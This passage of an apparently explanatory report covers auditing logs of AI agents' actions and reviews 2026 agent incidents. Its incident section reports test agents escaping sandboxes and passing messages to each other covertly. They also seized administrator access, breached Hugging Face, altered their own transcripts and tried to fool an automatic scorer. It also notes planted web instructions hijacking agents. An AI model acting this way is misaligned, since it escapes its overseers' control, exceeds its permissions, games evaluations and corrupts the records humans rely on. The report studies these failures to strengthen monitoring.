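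The auditor should test the same kind of action through several routes, including a command line, a browser and a second agent, because a recorder may capture one route and miss another. Agents don't always follow instructions, so the auditor must first confirm that each action happened. If an agent was told to delete a dummy file and the file is still there, the lack of a log entry for the deletion isn't evidence that the recorder missed it.

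Suppose the auditor plants 60 deletions and finds all 60 in the log. If the recorder missed 5% of such actions, the chance of finding all 60 would be

0.95^60 = 0.046

or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the recorder misses fewer than 5% of deletions like these. The test can't rule out a miss rate of 1%, because a recorder that missed 1% would still catch all 60 more than half the time. Ruling that out with the same confidence takes 299 planted actions without a miss.

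These figures apply only to actions like the planted ones. If all 60 tests went through the command line, the auditor learns little from them about deletions made through a browser. The operator's staff shouldn't know which actions are tests, because staff who know could watch the recorder more carefully or add missing entries by hand. One senior manager has to know, so that nobody reports the $1 payment to the police. The auditor can give a sealed list of the tests to a third party beforehand to prevent a later argument over what the auditor planted.

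The company must then leave the tests out of its monthly report. Sixty planted deletions would otherwise inflate the June figure of 1,900 by 3%.

### Sampling the categories

The auditor next tests whether the entries are in the right categories. Checking 1,000,000 calls by hand would take far too long, so they need a sample. The most obvious choice is a random 1% of the calls, or 10,000.

This sample would contain one of the 100 payments on average. The chance that it contains none is

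0.99^100 = 0.37

or 37%. It would miss the $120,000 payment 99% of the time. It would contain about 9,000 reads, most of them harmless. A larger random sample barely helps, since even a sample of 100,000 calls would miss the largest payment nine times out of ten.

*Stratified sampling* solves this by dividing the calls into groups, called strata, and sampling each at its own rate. The auditor checks every payment, a large share of the deletions and a small share of the reads. People label the chosen calls without seeing the log's categories, and the auditor compares their labels with those categories. Suppose the totals in the log match the June report and the results are as follows.

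| Category in the log | Calls | Checked | Calls that each checked call represents | Found in the wrong category | Estimated total in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent deletions | 1,900 | 380 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Messages | 6,000 | 400 | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Reversible writes | 92,000 | 920 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Reads | 900,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 900 |
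| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,800 | | 23 | 1,531 |

The auditor checked fewer than half as many calls as in the 1% sample, yet checked all the payments. To estimate the total for the whole month, the auditor multiplies the errors found in each group by the number of calls that each checked call represents, and adds the results:

estimated errors = sum over all groups of (calls in the group ÷ calls checked) × errors found

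This gives 1,531 calls in the wrong category, or about 0.15% of the total. Dividing the 23 errors by the 4,800 checked calls would give 0.48%, about three times too high, because payments and deletions deliberately make up a much larger share of the sample than of all calls.

The weights also correct the count for a single category. Suppose one of the three wrongly labelled reads was really a permanent deletion, and the errors among the payments, messages and writes involved no deletions. That one call represents 300, so the estimated number of permanent deletions is

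1,900 − 40 + 300 = 2,160

The estimate is very uncertain because most of the change comes from one call. The 95% confidence interval for the number of deletions hidden among the reads is about 8 to 1,700.

The auditor can improve the estimate by concentrating the checks where mistakes are likely. Suppose 45,000 of the reads went through general-purpose tools and the rest through single-purpose ones, whose labels the auditor can check once per tool. The auditor can then use all 3,000 checks on the 45,000 calls, so that each check represents only 15 calls. If 300 of those calls are really deletions, the auditor should find about 20, and the likely range narrows to roughly 180 to 460.

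A company that makes 100,000 payments a month won't find it practical to check them all. Financial auditors often use *monetary unit sampling*, which gives each dollar, not each payment, the same chance of selection. For the invented company's $250,000, they could pick one dollar in every $5,000 and check the payment it belongs to. This would always select the $120,000 payment, while a smaller payment of average size ($1,313) would have about a 26% chance of selection.

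The auditor must choose which calls to check, since an operator that picked its own sample could leave out the embarrassing ones. The audit must also take place before the company deletes the content of the calls.

### Checking for tampering

Reconciliation and sampling show the state of the log on the day of the audit. To find out whether someone changed it earlier, the auditor recomputes the hash chain and compares the result with a hash obtained directly from the outside witness.

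If the company has no witness, the auditor has to rely on weaker evidence. The auditor can look for gaps in the entry numbers and list everyone with permission to change the log. The auditor can also use the agent's own account to try to delete an entry from a test copy, which is better evidence than a screenshot of the settings. Comparing the log's times with the processor's can also expose entries that someone added later. If the processor received a payment at 09:14, and an approval entry dated before then is in the 10:00 disk backup but not the 09:30 one, someone probably wrote the approval after the payment.

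### Rebuilding the report

Finally, the auditor writes a separate program that rebuilds the report from the log. Using the company's reporting program would repeat any mistakes in it, such as counting the "success" entries from both before and after a payment. The new totals should match the published ones, including the May figures that the company restated under June's definitions.

A report can match the log and still be wrong. In the June example, the company reported $250,000 in payments, the total in its log, but reconciliation found another $13,000. The company also reported that a person approved 38 of the 40 payments above $1,000. Two of the unexplained payments were above that limit, so unless someone finds approvals for them, the figure should be 38 of 42.

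The auditor needs to check the report's explanations as well as its numbers. The June report blamed a faulty rule for the two payments that went through without approval. To confirm this, the auditor needs to know what the rule was at the time, who changed it and when the company fixed it. A log of tool calls contains none of this information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording decisions about a system as well as its technical history. For the company, that would mean keeping each version of its payment rules and category definitions, with the name of the person who approved it.

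The auditor should also consider whether accurate figures are misleading. Using only numbers that pass the tests, the company could announce that 99.2% of its agents' actions were reversible or changed nothing, without mentioning the $120,000 payment.

### Who should hold and check the records

People disagree about whether companies should report on themselves, hire independent auditors or open their records to regulators. California's SB 53 relies mostly on companies' own reports. A company understands its system best, can report a problem within days, and doesn't have to show anyone else its customers' data. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

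These protections work best against lies that an employee knows about. They do little when a company mistakenly believes its log is complete, because neither the company nor its staff would know of anything to correct. The legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not all consistent or sufficient. Kuan argues that giving a customer your own logs and asking for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". The two unexplained payments above support his argument, because nobody could have found them in the company's own records.

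Illinois chose independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their methods work. The weakness is that the developer hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Illinois bans financial conflicts of interest, but the developer still pays the auditor. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper (2026) would have the government license and oversee auditors. Auditors could then lose their licenses, although developers would still choose among them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement.

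Regulators don't depend on the company for their fees in the same way, and they can demand records the company would prefer to keep private. Under the EU's July amendment, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, appoint independent auditors and order it to keep data. But these powers mainly cover systems whose maker also makes the underlying model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. A company that builds agents on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority. Regulators also can't inspect every operator, so they are more likely to investigate after something has gone wrong, when a log kept for only six months may already have been deleted.

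The strongest objection to outside access is privacy, because customers never agreed to let an auditor read their emails, medical records and bank details. Most tests need very little of this content, which partly answers the objection. An auditor needs reference numbers, amounts and payees to reconcile payments, and only categories and counts to rebuild the report. The auditor can run the tests that need more on the company's premises and take away only the results. VDE reports that the draft ISO standard would let outsiders have logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion.

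That answer is weakest for reads, which often have no outside record, so an auditor can check them only by opening the entries. The auditor in the example would open 3,000 of them, and if they were a random sample, about 30 would involve bank or health records. An auditor could replace names with codes before anyone labels the calls, but someone would still see private information. Skipping the reads would leave 90% of the log unchecked, including every read of a customer's medical history. Customers are probably safer if an auditor bound to secrecy sees a few dozen records than if nobody checks an agent that can open all of them.

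Companies also object that records could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. In its January request, NIST asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. SB 53 and SB 315 address both concerns through redaction. Under SB 53, a developer can remove trade secrets and security details from a published document, but must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, according to DLA Piper, the auditor gets all necessary materials but must follow the developer's confidentiality rules, and the public gets a redacted report. These concerns are a good reason to limit what a company publishes, but not to keep the records from an auditor, who already has to keep them secret.

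Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. If each call takes two minutes to check, the 4,800 calls in the example take 160 hours, or four weeks of work for one person. If two people label every call independently, the total doubles to 320 hours. The European Union had costs like these in mind when it postponed the high-risk duties, and the California law limits its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

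A small operator can still run the most useful tests. Software can do most of the matching of 103 payments to a log, and a person can investigate the three that don't match. Checking all 100 payments and the 380 sampled deletions by hand takes 16 hours. The operator can repeat these checks every month and leave the large sample of reads for an annual audit, as long as it keeps the content of those reads until then.

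## What logs showed in the agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested how useful records of agents' actions are. In the largest, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Others involved Australia's Medicare portal, breaches that Anthropic disclosed, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The Hugging Face incident is by far the best documented publicly, partly because both companies published accounts and an outside group examined the agents' transcripts.

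### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It gave each agent a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents, but some agents got out. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's live systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

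Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the combination of several alerts revealed the intruders. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first leak. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose agents they were.

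Hugging Face might have responded sooner. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of a later report. The worst of the attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

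OpenAI had much better records, including transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, but took about nine days to realise what had happened. When it read Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July it received an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems, which was separate from the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer.

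The two companies made the connection by comparing their records, which had credentials in common. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

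### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had detected parts of the problem well before the attack. Agents had begun leaving messages for each other on an internal server meant to supply them with software, and had used it to reach the internet.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board in June |
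| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server and blocked some routes, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

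The first of these warnings came more than six weeks before the leak at Hugging Face, and the second two weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't recognise the significance of the message board in early July.

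OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which a model examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and no outsider has confirmed it. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since responders investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue. A new rule may help more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

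### What Hugging Face could rebuild

News reports said that the attack involved about 17,600 actions, a figure from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. An accompanying online replay of the same title gives the exact total as 17,613, in about 6,280 groups.

This count covers only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the true number is probably higher. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation. The agents had used a computer outside both companies as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that computer and matched them with its own platform's logs. The press was therefore right that the logs were incomplete.

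The total also includes actions outside Hugging Face. According to noze, 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed leak.

The total also does not measure harm. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, also pointed out that the agents asked for a simulation whenever they sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services. A classifier that used only the command's name would have counted deletions that never happened.

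The logs contained the data the agents sent, but the agents had scrambled much of it, and noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face had to decode the rest. It used AI agents for much of the analysis, which it estimates took hours instead of days.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help investigate the logs, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An operator that plans to investigate its logs with AI should check beforehand that its model will read them.

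### What the transcripts added

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

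The transcripts changed the explanation of the agents' motives as well as the numbers. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar account. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and already believed this. METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' reasoning at the time. A log of actions alone might not distinguish the two motives, since an agent looking for solutions could open the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer.

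Counting raw entries can also be misleading, as the message board shows. The copy had about 1.2 million entries that belonged to messages or files, but agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. A program that counted every piece as a message would have reported about 17 times too many messages.

Even these records had gaps. METR tested their completeness by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing records were lost when the agents' sandboxes reset, and some transcripts seemed to end early.

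The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious alterations but couldn't rule out subtler ones. It was also unsure whether agents had edited the message board, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the systems that held it. Hashes of the board stored earlier with an outside witness could have shown whether agents had edited it.

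METR never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

METR's findings also depended on which transcripts it received. OpenAI first gave it about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. An investigator who sees only transcripts with obvious signs of an attack will learn little about agents that used the board without joining the attack.

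Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so people could not read everything by hand. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, to have AI agents analyse the data. Those agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and others tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

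The AI readers in METR's analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they rest largely on simple searches, but METR's account of the agents' motives depends much more on the AI readers' judgement.

Few incidents justify this much work. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. That seems sensible, provided companies keep the transcripts of the other incidents in case one turns out to be worse than it first looked.

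### Failures to record and failures to look

The Medicare and Anthropic cases took much longer to become known. The Medicare access took place on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that a review had found breaches dating back to April.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First confirmed leak, 11 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off, 13 July | About 2.5 days |
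| Hugging Face | First confirmed leak, 11 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Medicare | Access, 18 June | OpenAI became aware, August | 44 to 74 days |
| Medicare | Access, 18 June | Government told, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic | Earliest breaches, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | At least 91 days |

The 84 days in the Medicare case combine two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the access, and the government heard about it 10 to 40 days later. Better logging or monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. The second depended on how quickly people investigated and decided to tell the government, and on whether any law set a deadline.

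The dates don't show whether OpenAI lacked a record of the Medicare access or had one that nobody had read. OpenAI would need to add a recorder if there was no record, or have a person or program check the record sooner if there was one.

Anthropic's case looks more like a failure to check the evidence it had. A review in July found a breach from April, so some evidence must have survived, and it could probably have revealed the breach earlier. Keeping that evidence was still worthwhile, because without it the review would have found nothing and might have wrongly reassured everyone.

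OpenAI's main failures in the Hugging Face case were in monitoring and response. The company had transcripts of the tests, but its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work. Other tools raised alerts, but responders underestimated how serious they were. Hugging Face also had useful signals but was slow to combine them. Storing more data would have done little to speed up either company's response.

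The logs also had omissions, such as missing times and gaps left by resets, which made it harder to reconstruct events. These omissions don't explain why OpenAI let the tests continue in June.

### A count from 122 test runs

In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of the runs. It could give a share because it had a fixed set of runs to examine, including the 112 in which it found nothing. If these were a random sample of similar runs, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 14%.

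A share like this can't be calculated from METR's figures. The 1,200 agents are those that used the message board, out of the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI had launched. About 6% of agents used the board if the total was 20,000, but only 1.3% if it was 90,000. METR's transcripts also can't be used to estimate how agents usually behave, because OpenAI selected them for their connection to the board or the attack.

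The institute's count also requires a definition of "unsanctioned", which depends on an agent's permissions rather than the consequences of its actions. Whether an agent had permission to open a website depends on its instructions and the rules of the test, so the same call could be acceptable in one run and forbidden in the next, with identical effects. To count such actions, an investigator needs to know what each agent was allowed to do as well as what it did. The total of 19 also doesn't measure severity, since a forbidden page view and a forbidden deletion would each add one.

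### What a monthly count would have shown

If OpenAI had counted its test agents' actions each month in the invented company's five categories and published the counts on the tenth of the next month, July's report would have appeared on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI worked out what had happened. The report would probably have shown no payments and few, if any, permanent deletions. Most of the theft would have been counted under "read", where a few thousand extra calls could easily go unnoticed.

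A separate line for changes to access rights, one of the classes that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, would have been much more informative. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The expected number was zero, so even one should have worried a reader. Agents had created the first two on 26 June, so a June report published on 10 July would have included them, a day before the leak at Hugging Face. But responders had already found an unauthorised account on 5 July, and OpenAI still restarted the tests two days later.

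Refused and failed calls could also have helped reveal the attack, since most of the recovered actions failed. A sudden rise in the total number of failures is easy to see, but agents also fail often during ordinary work, and more often on impossible tasks.

Other findings needed individual log entries or full transcripts.

| Finding | Monthly count | Individual log entries | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
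| Agents created administrator accounts | Yes, if access changes have their own line | Yes | Yes |
| Agents had taken Hugging Face's credentials | No | Yes, after decoding | Yes |
| An agent accessed the Medicare portal | No | Yes, if entries name the outside site | Yes |
| About 700 agents joined one attack | No | Only if entries identify each agent and its targets | Yes |
| An action broke the agent's instructions | No | Only alongside the instructions | Yes, if they include the instructions |
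| Agents wanted to fool the scorer | No | No | Yes, with some uncertainty |

The Medicare access is the hardest of these to find with totals, because a single access barely changes any category's total when a company's agents make millions of calls. A list of every outside organisation that agents contacted for the first time that month would be much shorter than the log, and a government health portal would stand out on it. The same list might have helped Anthropic find its breaches before July, if its recorder captured the names of the sites.

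The message board would have been difficult to recognise even in a detailed log. Each message looked like an ordinary request to the server, and the agents were using access that OpenAI had given them for installing software. A sharp rise in the number of entries might have made someone curious, but they would still have had to read a few entries to discover that supposedly isolated agents were sending messages to each other.

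## Estimating risk from counts of actions

A monthly count can tell a company's directors how often its agents paid or deleted something. To estimate the risk, they also need to know how often such actions go wrong and how much a mistake costs. They can then multiply these numbers for each category and add up the results:

expected harm = sum over all categories of (exposure × error rate × loss per error)

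*Exposure* is the number or value of actions in which a given kind of harm could have occurred. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers start from the same calculation when pricing cover for AI agents.

Suppose that in another month with 1,000,000 calls, the invented company's agents make mistakes in 0.1% of irreversible calls and 1% of all other calls.

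| Group | Calls | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible calls | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| Other calls | 992,000 | 1% | 9,920 |

The irreversible mistakes do more harm in total only if they cost, on average, over 1,240 times as much as the ordinary ones. If staff can fix each ordinary mistake for $1, all 9,920 cost $9,920. The eight irreversible mistakes might all be confirmations sent to the wrong address, which cost almost nothing. But if one of them is a $120,000 payment to a fraudster, it costs about 12 times as much as all the ordinary mistakes. The directors can't tell from the number of calls which group deserves more attention.

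Expected harm is an average over many months, so it can be a poor guide to any single month. Suppose the company makes its usual 100 payments, worth $250,000 in total, and each has a 0.1% chance of going to the wrong account and never being recovered. The expected loss is $250 a month. In about nine months out of ten the company would lose nothing, and about once in a thousand months it would lose the $120,000 payment.

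### Where the numbers come from

The log is usually the best source for exposure. Insurers typically use a company's size or revenue instead. Trout and colleagues call this crude, because one firm may use AI only to summarise occasional documents while another of the same size runs many customer-service agents. They want model providers to send usage measurements to insurers, much as devices in cars send driving data to motor insurers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this idea, but the criticism of revenue is sound.

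A count of calls or sessions can still overstate exposure when the harm is possible in only some of them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted hazards, including instructions meant to hijack an agent, in material that the agent might not read. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B and GPT-5.6 luna each misbehaved in 10% of the runs with planted instructions, so they looked equally safe. But Qwen had read the instructions in only 44% of those runs, and GPT in 62%. In the runs where the model had read them, Qwen misbehaved 22% of the time and GPT 15%.

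The log's error rates include only mistakes that someone noticed. In June, the company confirmed 33 errors among its irreversible calls, or 0.41%, and 322 among its ordinary calls, or 0.03%. In the example above, ordinary calls had the higher rate. The company's ordinary calls may have been more reliable, or their mistakes may have been harder to notice. To find out, staff would have to check a random sample of all calls, including those nobody had complained about, against what customers had asked for.

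Even an accurate count of harmful errors depends on both the agent's reliability and the quality of the checks around it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a system fails separately from how often a failure causes harm. This requires a record of near misses, which are failures caught before they caused harm. Suppose five of the 14 payments that the company's software refused in June were the agents' mistakes. Adding the three wrong payments that went through gives eight mistakes in 114 attempts, or 7%, of which the checks caught five. Another company might also have three wrong payments because its agents made only three mistakes and its checks caught none. The first company should improve its agents and the second should improve its checks, but a report of completed errors would look the same for both.

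The loss per error is the hardest number to find. A payment's log entry contains the amount, but the loss could be smaller if the supplier returns the money, or larger if the company also owes late fees. For a deletion, the log may contain the number of records but not what they were worth to the customer. Trout and colleagues know of hardly any public incident databases that include exact costs. They suggest using the costs of similar mistakes by people as estimates, and deliberately attacking a system to find out how bad a failure could get.

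Incident databases can't easily supply the error rate either. They mostly capture incidents that attract attention, and they may not count single errors. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, one record can represent an event, a whole campaign or a vulnerability, so dividing the number of records by the number of tool calls would give a meaningless rate.

### Harms that nobody has observed

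Suppose researchers searched all 998,481 calls in Anthropic's sample for one kind of harm, such as an agent emptying a company's bank account, and found no cases. The true rate could still be above zero. If each call has a probability p of causing the harm, and the calls are independent, the chance of finding no cases in n calls is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3/n, or about 3 per million for Anthropic's sample. At that rate, a billion calls would include about 3,000 cases.

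Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient had in a trial, but it can make them seem more common than they are. The result is an upper limit, so the true number of cases in a billion calls could be 3,000, three or none.

The limit applies only to calls like those in the sample. About 8,000 of the calls in Anthropic's sample were apparently irreversible. If only irreversible calls can cause the harm and the sample contains no cases, the rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700 irreversible calls. If the irreversible share of calls later rose from 0.8% to 8%, that rate would produce 30,000 cases in a billion calls instead of 3,000. The sample also came from one provider over a few months, so it is weak evidence about agents built on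 other models.

For the invented company's payments, the limit is much weaker. A month with no mistakes in 100 payments is consistent with an error rate as high as 3%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the company would need about 30,000 payments without a mistake, which would take 25 years. Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles.

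The rule also assumes that the researchers would have recognised every case. If a trial found no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a classifier finds only a share d of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With a miss rate of 17%, as in one of Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the limit for the million calls rises from 3 to 3.6 per million. With the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests, it rises to about 16 per million. If the classifier can't recognise the harm at all, we can't calculate a limit from the fact that it found no cases.

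A complete log removes the uncertainty from sampling. Similarly, *Missing data as data* points out that if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is much better evidence than if 10% do. A company that checks every payment in June and finds no mistakes knows that June had none, assuming it checked properly and the log was complete. It still needs the rule of three to estimate the risk in July, because July's payments will be new.

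### Why a shared model breaks independence

Independence means that a failure in one call doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Failures of agents built on the same model tend not to be independent. Suppose an update makes the model read the date 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March. On the same day, every invoice agent on that model could start paying bills a month late. A million calls from before the update would contain no sign of the problem, and another million from the same period would add almost no information about it.

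*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or underlying design. Using models from several providers only partly reduces this overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

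Errors also cluster within a task. In all 15 models that *CLASHarness* (2026) tested, failed checks tended to occur together, apparently because an agent had misunderstood the whole task. If an agent misunderstands which supplier a customer means, that one misunderstanding may lead to three wrong calls, for the payment, the ledger entry and the confirmation email.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much information several agents add when their errors are related. If m agents have errors with correlation ρ (rho), they provide as much information as this many independent agents:

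effective number = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that number above ten. The formula describes agents that read the same evidence, but survey statisticians also use it for people sampled in groups, such as households. Suppose Anthropic's sample of 998,481 calls consisted of groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The sample would then provide about as much information as 9,900 independent calls. The upper limit on the rate of an unobserved harm would rise from 3 per million to roughly 300 per million, or 300,000 cases in a billion calls. The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and nobody has published the real figure for tool calls.

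Correlation makes errors cluster without changing their expected number. An average of eight irreversible errors a month could mean eight every month, or none for 99 months and 800 in the hundredth. A company could probably absorb the first pattern but might not survive the second. Insurers worry even more, because one faulty model could cause losses for many of their customers at once, a risk they would miss if they looked only at expected harm. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and think that this risk is currently low or that insurers can exclude it from their policies, but expect it to grow quickly.

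### What a record of single calls leaves out

Stein notes that some actions are harmful only in combination. Suppose a company requires approval for payments over $1,000, and an agent makes five payments of $950 to the same account. The agent has sent $4,750 without anyone's approval. Adding up the expected harm of each call misses this, because no single payment breaks a rule.

To find such cases, the company needs to link calls into sessions, and link sessions that involve the same customer or payee. It can't examine every combination of calls. Even if it looks only at pairs within a session, an eight-call session has 28 pairs, so 125,000 such sessions have 3.5 million. It is more practical to define the dangerous patterns in advance, such as several payments just below the limit, and count the sessions that contain them.

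Some combinations involve agents at different companies. For example, Stein describes many financial agents withdrawing money at the same time and causing something like a bank run. Each company's log would show an ordinary withdrawal, and only a bank or regulator with records from many companies could see the pattern. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

The order of the calls matters too. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much a log can reveal about the effect of a new safety rule. Suppose a rule would have stopped a session at its third call, and the log records only that the session caused harm. The rule would have prevented harm at the fourth call but not at the second. In their experiments, not knowing when the harm occurred raised the highest harm rate they had to allow for by up to 2.5 times. Collecting more sessions without recording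 when harm occurred wouldn't help.

**Logs often omit an action's purpose.** A security tester and a thief can use the same command to copy a password file. To tell them apart, the log would need to include the user's instruction and the permission behind it, such as a contract for the test. A thief can claim to be a tester, so the company may still have to ask the owner of the targeted system whether it agreed to the test.

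**A test can look like a real action.** Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades in its sample had taken place. If half of its 8,000 or so irreversible calls went to dummy systems, only about 4,000 were real. Tests can also distort the error rate, because researchers deliberately choose difficult or dangerous situations. Operators could label their test environments in each request, though a receipt from a real bank would be stronger evidence than a label that a payment was genuine.

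**An action's effects can continue after the call ends.** An agent might email a customer the wrong price, and the company might lose money when the customer places an order a week later. The log would record only that the email was delivered. To connect the email with the loss, the company needs reports of outcomes, such as complaints, refunds and insurance claims, that refer to the original session. These reports arrive slowly. Trout and colleagues warn that claims can take a year or more to inform insurers' other work, by which time the agent may be very different.

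The cause may also lie outside the company's systems. If an instruction on a web page hijacks an agent, the page's owner can change the page before anyone investigates. Saving a copy of what the agent read, at least for sessions with an irreversible action, would preserve the evidence.

**Some actions never reach the log.** The auditor in the earlier example found 103 payments, but the company's log had only 100 completed ones. Even if the company had found every mistake among those 100, it would not know whether the other three were correct. With three mistakes already found, between three and six of the 103 payments could be wrong, or 2.9% to 5.8%. This range widens as more actions go unrecorded, and only outside records, such as the bank's, can narrow it.

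**Counts from an old log may not apply once the agent or its rules change.** If the company changes the model, or lets an agent try again after a refusal, the agent may do things that appear nowhere in the log. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 sessions, which wasn't enough to judge two rules that could change what the agent did. They restored saved copies of the test environment and reran only the sessions that each rule would have interrupted. They reached the same decisions as in live tests, with half as many agent calls. This worked in a closed test environment, but a company can't restore a customer's bank account to an earlier state to rerun a session.

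*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that none of the test results and incident reports it reviewed recorded enough to estimate the rates of the failures it studied. It recommends keeping one record for each attempted action, with whether it was blocked and a label shared by all attempts from the same task. It also treats a run that used up its budget as unfinished. Counting such a run as safe would be a mistake, because the agent might have failed a few steps later.

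### Approved by a person, but not part of the task

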